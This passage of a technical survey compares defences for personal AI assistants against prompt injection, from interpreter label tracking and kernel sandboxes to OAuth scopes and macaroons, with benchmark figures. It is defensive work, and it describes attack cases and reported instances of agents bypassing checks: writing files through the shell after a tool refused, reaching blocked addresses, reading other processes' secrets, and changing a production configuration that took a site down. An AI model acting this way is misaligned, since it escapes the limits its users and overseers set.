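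PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid plans that the policies would block. It also lets the user endorse a piece of data, or mark it as trusted. Suppose a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, each of which needs a consequential call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the assistant reads the email without endorsement, but only has to answer once if they endorse the email first. That endorsement also covers any malicious instruction the user overlooked in the email.

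*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, an execution environment designed specifically for personal assistants. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, which trust the planning model as long as it reads only trusted text, GAAP trusts neither the model nor the user's prompt. It stores private items under names such as "date of birth", and the model writes a plan using those names. GAAP's interpreter fills in the values, so the model's provider does not receive them unless the user agrees.

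When a plan would disclose an item to someone new, GAAP prompts the user for permission and can store the answer for that item and recipient. In case B, it would prompt the user to decide whether this buyer may have the home address. GAAP also logs disclosures, so if the assistant gave an airline the user's passport number yesterday and is about to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend today, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number. However, GAAP protects only confidentiality, so an injected instruction to delete a file can succeed if it discloses nothing.

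### What the tests found

Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. Attackers plant instructions in the data. The rows below come from tests with different models and sets of tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Questions to the user |
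|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 0 | 37.5% (66.7% without policies) | Not measured |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, o4-mini | 0, if the user refuses malicious calls | 75.7% | 36.8 in total |
| PRUDENTIA | AgentDojo, o4-mini | 0, if the user refuses malicious calls | 73.2% | 19.2 in total |
| GAAP | Its designers' own 20 tasks and variations, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Two fewer of the 20 than an unprotected agent | 1.5 per task |

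The CaMeL figures come from a rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which also sorts the 144 pairs of banking task and attack by what the attack required. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a tool call that would not normally appear in the program for the user's task. Separating the two models is nearly always enough to stop these attacks, as it is in the plain version of case A. The policies matter for the other 47 pairs, in which the program already contains a call that the attacker can exploit.

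In Costa and colleagues' original test of FIDES, attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and never against FIDES with its policies on. But FIDES completed only 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the setting, compared with 70% to 99% for the unprotected agent. That test used GPT-4o and didn't let the agent ask the user questions. FIDES did much better when it used the newer o4-mini and could ask questions. PRUDENTIA needed about one question for every four completed tasks, roughly half as many as FIDES.

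The evaluation tested GAAP against seven kinds of attack. Each worked on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent, and five worked against an agent with a second model judging its tool calls. On two outside benchmarks, GAAP completed at most 10% fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, although the test assumed a user who approved every disclosure. Remembering the user's answers cut the number of questions to the user from 3.8 to 1.5 per task on average, and from 57 to 7 in one early task. GAAP also cost 2.9 times as much to run as the unprotected agent and took 188 seconds per task instead of 28, because the model has to write plans for situations that may never arise.

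### IronCurtain, a working assistant

Niels Provos built an assistant around fixed rules after watching the open-source assistant OpenClaw spread with few safeguards. *IronCurtain* (Provos, 2026) presents the prototype, which reads and writes files, manages code with the version-control tool git, and searches the web. Users can send it jobs from a phone through the messaging app Signal.

Every action passes through one trusted process, which allows it, denies it or asks the user. In the simpler mode, the model writes small programs that run in a sandbox with no access to files or the network, so they can act only by sending requests to the trusted process. The other mode puts a complete agent such as Claude Code into a container without a network connection. The container holds a fake key for the model provider's service, and a proxy outside the container replaces it with the real one, so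 the agent has no real key to leak.

The user writes the policy in plain English, for example that the agent may do anything with git on the local machine but must ask before any other git operation. IronCurtain compiles this into a list of rules that allows `git_commit` and requires approval for `git_push`, and ordinary code applies the rules. Provos told Help Net Security (*IronCurtain*, 2026) that one model translates the text into rules, another component generates test cases to find gaps and contradictions, and a verifier compares the rules with the original intent.

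As an optional exception, a model acting as an auto-approver can decide that the user's instructions already cover an action. "Push my changes to origin" is clear enough to count as approval for a push, but "go ahead" is not. The auto-approver receives the user's words and a cleaned-up description of the action, which leaves little room for injection. However, a user who turns it on gives up deterministic enforcement for the decisions it makes.

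IronCurtain does not track labels through the model. According to its website, tracing where data came from becomes extremely difficult once a model has summarised or rearranged it. CaMeL and FIDES avoid much of that difficulty by keeping the data out of the planner's input. Without labels, a rule cannot distinguish an address the user typed from one in an email, so it must either require the user's confirmation for both or allow both.

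### When the plan depends on what the assistant reads

People often want an assistant to read something and then decide what to do. No one can write a complete program for "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" without first reading the inbox. Costa and colleagues classified only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as dependent on data in this way, but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with many unexpected developments during tasks, according to figures that Stanley and colleagues cite.

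The planner can sometimes prepare for what it might find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with loops and branches before the assistant looks at the screen, and the program calls a quarantined model to answer questions about each screenshot. A plan can branch in a similar way on FIDES's yes-or-no answers. GAAP goes further by letting the model read intermediate results and write a new plan, with every later call inheriting the labels of what the model read. GAAP's better results on AgentDyn suggest that much of CaMeL's loss came from forbidding new plans. However, GAAP gives up protection against harmful actions that disclose nothing.

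No design can let the content of an untrusted email freely determine which consequential actions an assistant takes and also guarantee that the email has no influence over them. Garby and colleagues describe a case in which CaMeL's planner was told to follow the instructions in a file and wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. With CaMeL's policies switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could then choose the tool. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discussed by Willison (2025), acknowledges this limit and proposes designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That tradeoff is reasonable for a personal assistant that falls back on asking the user, but less so if the user gives up and switches the protection off.

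### False text that breaks no rule

In case A, the quarantined model can still write a false summary. It might report that the accountant needs the tax return today at a new address, and the user might then send it there themselves. The interpreter has worked correctly, because it showed untrusted text to a permitted reader. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only alter text in this way as successful, because the policies that FIDES enforces do not cover them.

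Such an attack can also trigger payments. Garby and colleagues built an agent, RANDORI, whose planner can decide to endorse certain untrusted data before it has read any. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against it. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent also failed at legitimate tasks of the same kind. Task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from about 65% to 54% with another.

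The rules still limit the damage. An attacker who controls a bill can change that bill, but cannot make the assistant search for tax returns. The runtime can also show the user that an account number came from an email and has never appeared in an earlier payment. However, labels cannot establish whether the bill is genuine.

### Each developer has to get it right

Label tracking is easy to get slightly wrong. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL's interpreter that depends on code that does not run. Suppose a program sets `rich` and `flag` to true. If the account balance is above some limit, it sets `flag` to false. Then, if `flag` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. At the end, `rich` is true exactly when the balance is above the limit. But in that case the program skips the line that changes `rich`, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret. An email sent only when `rich`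 is true then reveals that the balance is above the limit.

Another leak occurs outside the interpreter, in the ordinary Python code that starts a new attempt when a program fails. The new attempt keeps no labels from the last one. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can cause many attempts can extract the secret one bit at a time. If specialists in prompt injection left such gaps, the average developer of a mail assistant will probably leave more.

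Developers would have less work to do if they shared the difficult parts. Garby and colleagues wrote their interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that secrets cannot influence public results except in a few stated ways. Other developers could build on this interpreter without repeating the proof. Stanley and colleagues propose a public library of descriptions that state who receives the data in each tool call, and they report that writing the description for one server takes minutes. But the proof covers only the interpreter, and someone still has to label each tool's results correctly and add labels to years of existing mail and files.

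### A guard within the agent's reach

Application-layer rules also depend on where their enforcement code runs. If an assistant can run commands with its user's full rights, it may be able to edit the policy file, change the contact list or stop the runtime. However good the rules are, this violates Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes what two Microsoft engineers learned from a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which handles operational problems in companies' cloud systems. Narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval all helped. But a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". The team moved control out of the model and into the runtime around it, so that the agent could safely do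 more without approval. They kept human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

Mehta and Agarwal assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong, either because of a poisoned log entry or by mistake. They warn that if a control sits inside an environment the agent can influence, the agent could bypass it with a single tool call. Moving a rule from the prompt into code is therefore not enough if the agent can reach the code.

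*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) puts the decisive check in a separate program, the executor, which alone can send mail or make payments. The runtime proposes a complete request, and a policy engine approves exactly that request. The executor recomputes a cryptographic code over all the request's details, so changing the recipient after approval invalidates the approval. Private data also stays outside the runtime, which receives short summaries and reference numbers instead. On AgentDojo with the small model GPT-4o-mini, 0.64% of attacks succeeded, compared with 31.48% against the unprotected agent, and task completion without attacks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The protection holds even if an attacker takes over the runtime, as long as the runtime has no other route to the mail account.

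That condition is hard to meet when an assistant can use a command line. A mail tool has a field for the recipient, but the text of a shell command may reveal little about which files it will read or which servers it will contact. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a research paper with a hidden instruction to install a comparison tool. The installation overwrites protected files, and the tool then sends the user's confidential design document to the attacker.

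FLOWSH extends the labels of FIDES to such commands by running each command in a sandbox, adding the label of every file the command opens, and checking each network request before it leaves. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and the changes have passed the policy. On office-type tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it could not guarantee to be safe, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. FLOWSH relies on the operating system to observe which files a command opens and to block its other routes to the network.

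## Protection by the operating system

An assistant with a command line can get around the runtime's rules by writing a script that opens files and network connections directly. Supporters of protection by the operating system therefore want access checks in the kernel, the core program of the operating system, which every other program must go through to open files, make network connections or start new processes.

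### The case for the kernel

The argument for enforcing guarantees in the operating system has three premises: every harmful effect on the user's device passes through the kernel, the kernel runs with higher privilege than the assistant, and one mechanism covers all applications. If these hold, a kernel rule meets two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, because programs can neither avoid it nor tamper with it. Mainstream kernels fail his third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to verify; Linux, for example, has tens of millions of lines of code. Researchers have proved the correctness of seL4, a much smaller kernel, but laptops and phones run on far larger ones.

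Microsoft's announcement of its containers for agents, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." In its example, which involves no attacker, a coding agent has to update a website and is allowed to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site runs. The agent decides that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, and the change takes the site down. If the agent has only read access to the configuration file, the kernel blocks the change, whatever the model decides.

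### Does every harmful effect pass through the kernel?

On the device, this premise is close to true. To read a file from the disk, a program must make a system call. The processor then switches to the kernel, which checks the program's rights and returns either the data or an error. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly all reading of stored data on Unix-like systems goes through a single call, `read`. The exception is memory mapping, which lets a program read a file as if it were part of its own memory, but the kernel still checks the program's rights when the program opens the file.

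Many of the worst things a personal assistant can do happen on someone else's computer. To empty a mailbox, the assistant sends an encrypted request to the mail provider, whose server deletes the messages. The kernel on the user's laptop can block the connection, but it can't distinguish a request to delete from a request to search. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) makes the same point about Microsoft's containers, which cannot control whether a logged-in identity may change something in a remote account. If the assistant runs in its maker's data centre, the user's kernel doesn't handle its file access either.

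### Is the kernel out of the assistant's reach?

Processors enforce privilege levels, called rings on ordinary PCs. The kernel runs in ring 0 and applications run in ring 3, where they cannot write to the kernel's memory. Even if an email takes complete control of the model's output, an assistant running as an application has no more power over the kernel than any other application.

This protection fails if the assistant has administrator rights, because an administrator can change the rules that the kernel applies. Under Microsoft's published principles for Windows, an agent must never have more rights than the user who started it, and its privileges should be specific and limited in time. An administrator who gives an assistant all of their own rights would meet the first requirement but still lose the protection.

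Kernels also have bugs that let a program break out of its limits. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) cites research showing that language models are getting better at such escapes. For riskier work, it proposes micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart with help from the processor. A program that exploits a bug in its own kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

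### Does one mechanism cover every application?

A kernel rule applies to a mail program, a browser and a script the assistant has just written, without changes to any of them. This is an advantage over CaMeL or FIDES, which each developer has to build into an application correctly.

The kernel separates processes, but one process can carry out several tasks. If a runtime summarises mail in the morning and files a tax return in the afternoon within the same process, the kernel cannot give the two tasks different rights. Someone also has to write a policy for each assistant, and the same policy may have different effects on different systems.

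### An account for the assistant

The kernel records which account each process runs under, and any process it starts normally inherits that account. Each file has a list of accounts that may read or change it. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel checks whether the list allows the process's account to do so. By default, an assistant that the user launches runs under the user's account, so it can open any file the user can. If the assistant has its own account, it can open only what someone has shared with that account, and the system's logs show which actions were the assistant's.

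Windows has been moving in this direction since October 2025. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an agent workspace, a separate Windows session in which an agent has its own account and works alongside the user. Copilot Actions, an assistant that clicks and types in Windows programs, runs there. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promises to defend the workspace as a security boundary, which means it should treat any way to escape it as a vulnerability to fix. The feature started as a preview, off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, which enabled it for every user of the PC.

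The permissions in that preview were coarse. At first, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In December 2025 Microsoft let users choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow" for each agent. The choice covers all six folders together, so a user who gives an agent access to photos also gives it access to any tax return in Documents. An agent account can also open any folder shared with all users of the PC and, by default, use any program installed for all of them.

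Separate sessions protect the user's files and, according to Microsoft, also keep the agent away from the user's clipboard, windows and keyboard input, so it can't put up a fake password window on the user's desktop or type into the user's programs. Coding agents often run in the user's session because they need the user's tools. For these agents, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* suggests tagging their processes, filtering their file and network access and running their tool calls in containers. Tags only record who did something, so the filters and containers have to provide the protection.

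### Sandboxes

A sandbox can be narrower than an account and confine a single tool or command. Linux offers several building blocks:

- **Namespaces** give a process its own view of the system. A folder that is missing from that view can't be opened, because for this process it does not exist.
- **Landlock** lets a program give up some of its own rights, for instance to every folder but one. The program can't take them back, and any process it starts has the same limits. This requires no administrator.
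- **AppArmor** lets an administrator write a profile that lists the files and abilities a given program may use. The kernel applies the profile whenever that program runs.
- **Seccomp** limits which system calls a process may make.

Suppose an assistant has to convert a PDF that came by email. The runtime starts a converter. Before opening the PDF, the converter uses Landlock to give up access to all files except the PDF and one output folder. If the document exploits a bug in the converter, the attacker controls a program that can't open the user's other files.

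Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) gives developers one way to request such limits on several systems. The developer lists the files and network destinations a job needs, and MXC selects a mechanism to enforce those limits. For example, CodeReport Global's sample program gives a command read access to one folder, no network access and 30 seconds to run. The security firm Origin found that, on Windows, the preview of MXC creates a security identity for each named container. The container starts with almost no access, and firewall rules and file permissions can refer to its identity. On Linux, MXC uses namespaces and seccomp by default. GitHub's coding agent and OpenClaw both use MXC on Windows.

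The reference page *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* records that the documentation for MXC's June 2026 preview warned against treating any of its profiles as a security boundary yet. Microsoft also said that policies on Windows could not yet deny a particular path or filter connections by host. When Microsoft released version 1.0 on 7 October, companies were still waiting for tools to manage these containers on all their PCs, according to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026). CodeReport Global adds that the micro-VM version remained experimental and that one diagnostic mode switches off the sandbox's protection.

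### Filtering outbound connections

A leak usually needs a network connection, so an operating system can also limit leaks by restricting where a process connects. A common design blocks every connection except one to a proxy, a program that forwards traffic. The proxy checks each destination's name against a list and forwards only the allowed traffic.

The filter works only if the process has no other way to reach the network. In the MXC preview, the proxy on Linux and macOS was "cooperative", meaning that programs were asked to use it but could ignore it, as a script planted by an attacker would. The script can't bypass the proxy if it runs in a network namespace whose only exit is the proxy. Such a namespace would also have blocked the `ping` attack on Claude Code, as long as the proxy looked up only names on its list.

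Filters of this kind check where network traffic is going but usually can't read its encrypted contents. A personal assistant needs to reach a mail provider, a calendar and perhaps a file-sharing service. An attacker can open an account at any of these services, so a stolen file can leave through a connection the filter has to allow.

### Credentials outside the assistant's process

Programs often receive passwords and access keys as environment variables, settings that a process gets when it starts. Another process under the same account can usually read them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, asked three coding agents to read a secret from another process's environment variables. Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent masked the secret every time before printing it. The operating system allowed all three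 agents to read the secret, and the masking depended only on the model.

A safer arrangement puts the credential in a broker, a small program that runs under another account. The assistant sends the broker a request without the credential, and the broker adds it and forwards the request. IronCurtain's proxy works like this. The kernel stops the assistant from reading the broker's memory, so an attacker who controls the assistant can't steal the credential and use it later. During the attack, though, the attacker can still make the assistant ask the broker to send an email. The broker can block such requests only if it also checks what each one does.

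### Actions that applications declare

An operating system can get some of the information that the kernel lacks about what an application's actions mean if applications declare what they can do. Google introduced AppFunctions for this purpose in Android 16. An app declares functions, such as creating a note, and the type of each argument. An assistant with the required permission sends Android a request to run a function, and Android calls the app. Other programs can't call the app's function service directly, so the request has to go through the system.

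Since 2022, Apple's App Intents framework has let apps offer typed actions to Siri, Shortcuts and Spotlight search. Developers can require that the device be unlocked or that the user confirm before an action runs. Windows agent connectors expose an app's functions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A registry on the device lists the connectors, and Microsoft puts a proxy between them and the agent to handle consent, auditing and containment.

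If a mail app declares an action with fields for the recipient, the text and the attachment, the operating system gets the same information about the call as a runtime would. It can then require the user's approval before an attachment goes to a new recipient. An assistant that takes over its own runtime can't remove this check.

The check covers only actions that apps declare. If the assistant is also allowed to operate the mail app through the screen, it can press the "Send" button, and the operating system records only a click at some position. Many services exist only as websites and declare no actions. An app can also declare an action so broad, such as "run this command", that its arguments reveal little about what it will do.

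### Sixteen attacks on four assistants

Pirch and colleagues tested how well such protections work in assistants that people already use. They start from an analogy between the parts of an assistant and the parts of an operating system:

| Part of the assistant | Counterpart in an operating system |
|---|---|
| Language model | User, whom the system doesn't trust |
| Runtime | Kernel |
| Tools | System calls |
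| Skills (packaged instructions, sometimes with programs) | Programs |
| The model's input | Memory |
| Files | Storage |
| Gateway for messages | Network |
| Scheduled tasks | Scheduler |

In this analogy the runtime has the kernel's role, although it is an ordinary application. Securing an assistant *like* an operating system can therefore mean building better checks into the runtime without using the real kernel. Pirch and colleagues found that today's assistants often lack both kinds of protection. A real kernel runs with more privileges than the programs it controls, but in many of these assistants the model's instructions, the tools, the memory and the file checks all run with the same rights.

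The researchers chose four assistants with different designs. OpenClaw has many features and no sandbox by default. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite whose runtime executes many tools in its own sandboxes. Nanobot has a core loop of under 6,000 lines. Its sandbox is off by default, but the researchers turned it on because the documentation recommends it. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a container and filters its network traffic.

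Each attack started from a fresh copy of a virtual machine and arrived either in a chat message or through a malicious skill. A monitor in the real kernel recorded what the assistant did, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the assistant's own account to judge whether an attack had succeeded. They ran each attack three times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once. The assistant used Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model.

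The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each assistant.

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands and downloaded programs | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Leaks and tampering between users or skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Access to protected files and settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
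| Unwanted messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tampering with logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **Total** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

Sandboxes were largely effective against the attacks in the third row, which tried to rewrite the assistant's code, change its configuration, read its system prompt, list its environment variables and steal credentials from the user's home folder. All five attacks worked on OpenClaw. Against the three assistants with sandboxes, only two of 15 attempts succeeded. One changed IronClaw's configuration, and the other read NemoClaw's system prompt. Pirch and colleagues attribute both to small mistakes.

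In all four assistants, one user could obtain a secret that another user had told the assistant, and an attacker could get the assistant to message someone who had never written to it. A sandbox around the assistant doesn't prevent either failure, because both users' conversations are inside it and sending messages is part of the assistant's job. Leaks between users matter less for an assistant with a single owner, but they matter again if it also answers the owner's friends or colleagues. In case A, the tax return leaks through an unwanted message.

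NemoClaw's result also shows that a container is not enough. NemoClaw was the only one of the four to block requests to arbitrary web addresses, yet more attacks succeeded against it than against IronClaw or Nanobot. The assistant inside the container was still OpenClaw, with all its features and no internal separation between skills. IronClaw's total was lower partly because it lacks the features that four of the attacks target.

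The choice of model mattered more than the headline result suggests. With GPT-5.5 in place of Qwen, five of the 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw. Pirch and colleagues did not rework the failed attacks for the new model, so a determined attacker would probably succeed with more. In IronClaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret, but a simple prompt injection overcame the refusal. Six attacks still worked on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, including the unwanted message, so the stronger model hardly helped.

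### The view that the assistant is itself an operating system

Li and colleagues disagree about where the missing protection belongs. In their view, a modern agent already is an operating system. It shares out the computer's files, processes and connections among several tasks, it controls access to them through tool calls, and it keeps information from one session to the next. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart of each in current agents:

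- 11 work essentially as they do in an operating system.
- 26 exist, but their protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that the agent can get around.
- 14 exist in a form that behaves differently, such as a log that the agent itself can rewrite.
- 65 have no counterpart.

"Ring 0" in the paper's title is a metaphor, since agents run in ring 3 like any other application. But inside the agent there is only one level of privilege, so text from a stranger's email can lead to any action that the user's own request could. Li and colleagues accept that a host sandbox is a sound monitor at the agent's edge, but they object that it doesn't separate privileges inside the agent. For example, when an agent starts a sub-agent to handle part of a job, the sub-agent gets the same rights. In all 45 test runs, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could.

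Another test shows why a check in one tool isn't enough. With approval prompts turned off, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project folder. But the model wrote the file through the command line in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Similarly, the built-in web fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination, but a shell command reached a blocked internal address under all three agents.

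These results strengthen the case for enforcement in the operating system's own kernel, because a kernel rule on the process would have covered both the file tool and the command line. Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox in its normal modes for this reason. Li and colleagues are more persuasive about sub-agents, skills and stored notes, which often share a process and an account. Tampering with the assistant's notes or its other saved state can change what it does later without breaking any rule about files.

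The count of 65 missing mechanisms is uncertain because Li and colleagues tested 25 of the 116 in experiments and based 84 of their verdicts on their reading of documentation and design. An agent that lacks a textbook mechanism doesn't always have a security hole, and the underlying operating system can supply some of these mechanisms, such as a memory limit for the whole agent.

A developer can combine the two approaches by splitting the assistant into several processes. For example, one process could read email from strangers but have no access to files, while another makes payments and never receives raw email. The kernel can then enforce the boundary between them, just as it keeps websites apart in browsers that run each site in its own process. Each process needs its own model input, because the kernel can't separate the user's request from a stranger's email once both are in the same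 input. The developer must also decide what may pass between the processes.

### Case A under the kernel's rules

Suppose the user's assistant runs in a Windows agent workspace, the tax return is in Documents, and the model follows every instruction in the stranger's email. If the user has chosen "never allow" for the six folders, Windows blocks access to the file whatever the email says, and the attack fails.

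If the user chose "allow always" last week so that the assistant could sort some photos, the assistant can open the tax return. It then sends the file over its usual connection to the mail provider, which the network filter has to permit. If the user chose "ask every time" instead, they get a request for access to folders while waiting for a summary of new mail. They might find that suspicious, but the request doesn't mention a tax return or a stranger.

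The kernel can do even less if the accountant once emailed the tax return to the user, because the assistant can ask the mail provider to forward that message without opening any local file. But if the assistant can forward mail only through the mail app's declared function, the operating system can hold a message to an unknown recipient and ask the user.

Least privilege, which means giving each task only the access it needs, provides the strongest protection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize their inbox, and one email contains instructions to send the user's tax return to an attacker. The runtime can start the summary job in a separate process with no access to the user's folders, and connect it to a broker that can fetch mail but not send or forward it. The attack then fails wherever the tax return is stored. But the kernel has no way to determine that the job is a summary,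 so someone has to choose these limits before the assistant opens the first email. A request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox" would need much wider limits.

### Case B under the kernel's rules

In case B the assistant already has the home address in its memory or in the user's profile, so it does not need to open a forbidden file to answer the buyer. The reply goes to the marketplace's server, which the assistant must also reach for every other message about the sale. The kernel cannot distinguish a reply containing the home address from one saying "It's still available", because both are short encrypted messages to the same server.

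A declared action for replying to buyers would give the operating system the text of each message. The operating system could then ask the user to approve every reply, which would defeat the purpose of handing the sale to the assistant, or it could search the text for the address. A search would catch the full address but could miss a description such as "the blue house opposite the station". A search also can't tell whether the user has already agreed to a pickup.

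The operating system could instead protect the address at its source. The contacts app would release it only through a declared action, and the system would ask the user each time the assistant requested it for a new purpose. This works as long as the assistant has no other copy, but an assistant that reads its owner's mail will have seen the address in delivery notices within a few weeks.

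## Protection by protocols and credentials

Supporters of protection at the protocol layer argue that a service's server can check things the user's operating system can't. For example, a marketplace's server decrypts each message before delivering it, so it can detect a reply that contains a home address, which the operating system can't distinguish from any other reply. Much of what a personal assistant could leak or destroy is held by mail providers, banks and shops, outside the kernel's control. A request to empty a mailbox has to reach the mail provider, whichever device, app or script sends it. If the provider's server rejects the request, the mail survives, even if an attacker controls both the model and the runtime.

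To refuse the right requests, the server needs information showing that the assistant has fewer permissions than its user. Supporters of this approach therefore want the receiving service to check limits included in the request, in its credential, or with the data itself.

### Delegated access with OAuth

An assistant that logs in with the user's password can do everything the user can, and the service may not even notice that an assistant is involved. OAuth, the standard that most large online services use for delegated access, gives the assistant a separate credential called an access token. Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. Connecting an assistant to a calendar goes roughly like this:

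1. The runtime opens the user's browser at the calendar provider's authorisation server, with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The user logs in there and approves or refuses the list. The password never reaches the assistant.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the runtime with a short-lived code.
4. The runtime exchanges the code for an access token. It often also gets a refresh token, which it can use to obtain new access tokens later without asking the user again.
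5. The runtime attaches the access token to every request, and the calendar service checks it before doing anything.

The check in step 5 is deterministic. For a request r with token t, the service goes ahead only if

valid(t) and now < expiry(t) and audience(t) = this service and needed(r) ⊆ scopes(t)

The audience is the service for which the authorisation server issued the token, and needed(r) is the set of scopes that the request requires.

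### A token for this week's calendar

Suppose the user asks when they are free this week, and the assistant's only credential is a token for reading this week's events. An attacker has sent an invitation whose description contains instructions to delete the user's meetings and email next month's appointments to a stranger, and the model attempts both.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Thursday's events | Allowed | The token covers reading this week |
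| Read next month's events | Refused | The dates are outside the token's limit |
| Delete Thursday's meeting | Refused | The token covers only reading |
| Send an email | Refused by the mail service | The token's audience is the calendar service |

The refusals are guaranteed if the services check tokens correctly and the assistant can't reach any other credential. The attacker may still get this week's events if the assistant has another way to send text out, such as a web browser.

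Few services would issue such a token. Google's calendar scopes, for example, separate reading from editing but can't express a range of dates. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets a program request permission using structured fields for things like dates and amounts, but each service has to define and support those fields. If a service doesn't, a broker can hold the broad token and apply the narrower rule itself, but the broker then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

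### The same check in case A

In case A, a stranger emails to ask for the tax return, but the user has asked only for a summary. Gmail has separate scopes for reading and sending mail, but the reading scope covers the whole mailbox, including password-reset messages, and the sending scope covers every possible recipient.

Suppose the assistant's token has scopes for both reading and sending messages, and the tax return is attached to an old message to the accountant. The model generates a request to the provider to send that attachment to the attacker. The provider sends it because the token is genuine, current and meant for this provider, and its scopes cover the request.

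None of the conditions concerns who wanted the message sent. A valid token proves that the user once gave the assistant authority to send mail, but not that the user intended this email, because the runtime attaches the same token whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger. EMILIA Protocol's *MCP Authorization Best Practices*, from a developer of signed receipts for agents' actions, makes the same point about payments, noting that a refresh token shows that the user once agreed to the connection, not that they authorised today's transfer. Unlike the kernel, the mail provider can read the recipient and the attachment, but no field in the request records which text led the model to make it.

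A token limited to the read scope would stop the attack. Read access is enough to summarize mail, but an assistant that also answers mail needs permission to send it. In that case, the provider could add its own rule, such as holding attachments sent to new addresses until the user confirms them in the provider's app. This would work even if the attacker had taken over the runtime, as long as the assistant couldn't also operate that app.

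### Tokens that only get narrower

Assistants often hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which in current products tend to inherit all of the assistant's rights. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, let the holder of a token add restrictions without contacting the service. They rely on HMAC, a function that uses a secret key and a text to compute a short code from which the key cannot feasibly be recovered.

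The service keeps a secret key K and issues a token with an identifier and a signature s₀. Each added condition c₁, c₂ and so on produces a new signature, which uses the previous one as its key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The holder passes on the identifier, the list of conditions and only the latest signature. The next holder can use that signature to add another condition. To remove a condition, they would need the signature from before it was added, which they don't have and can't compute. The service has K, so it can recompute the chain and then check every condition against the request.

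In case A the runtime could take its broad mail token and add the conditions "read only", "messages since yesterday" and "expires in ten minutes". It would then start a sub-agent with the narrowed token to read the mail. Even if the stranger's email took complete control of the sub-agent, the sub-agent could not send anything with that token. Ordinary code has to add the conditions before any model reads the mail, and the sub-agent must not be able to reach the parent's broader token.

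Consumer mail and calendar services generally accept ordinary OAuth tokens, not macaroons. OAuth's Token Exchange lets a program send a token to the authorisation server and request one with fewer rights. The new token can also record which program is acting for whom. Unlike narrowing a macaroon, each exchange requires a call to the server, which decides whether the new token actually has fewer rights.

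### Payments that the user signs

A signed mandate can come closer to proving intent, because it ties the user's approval to one particular transaction. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 for this purpose. When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The assistant finds a product, and the shop produces a cart with the exact items and price, which it signs.
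2. The user's device displays the cart. If the user approves, the device signs it with a key that the assistant can't use. The result is called a cart mandate.
3. A separate payment mandate informs the bank or card network that an agent took part.
4. The recipients verify the signatures before the payment goes ahead.

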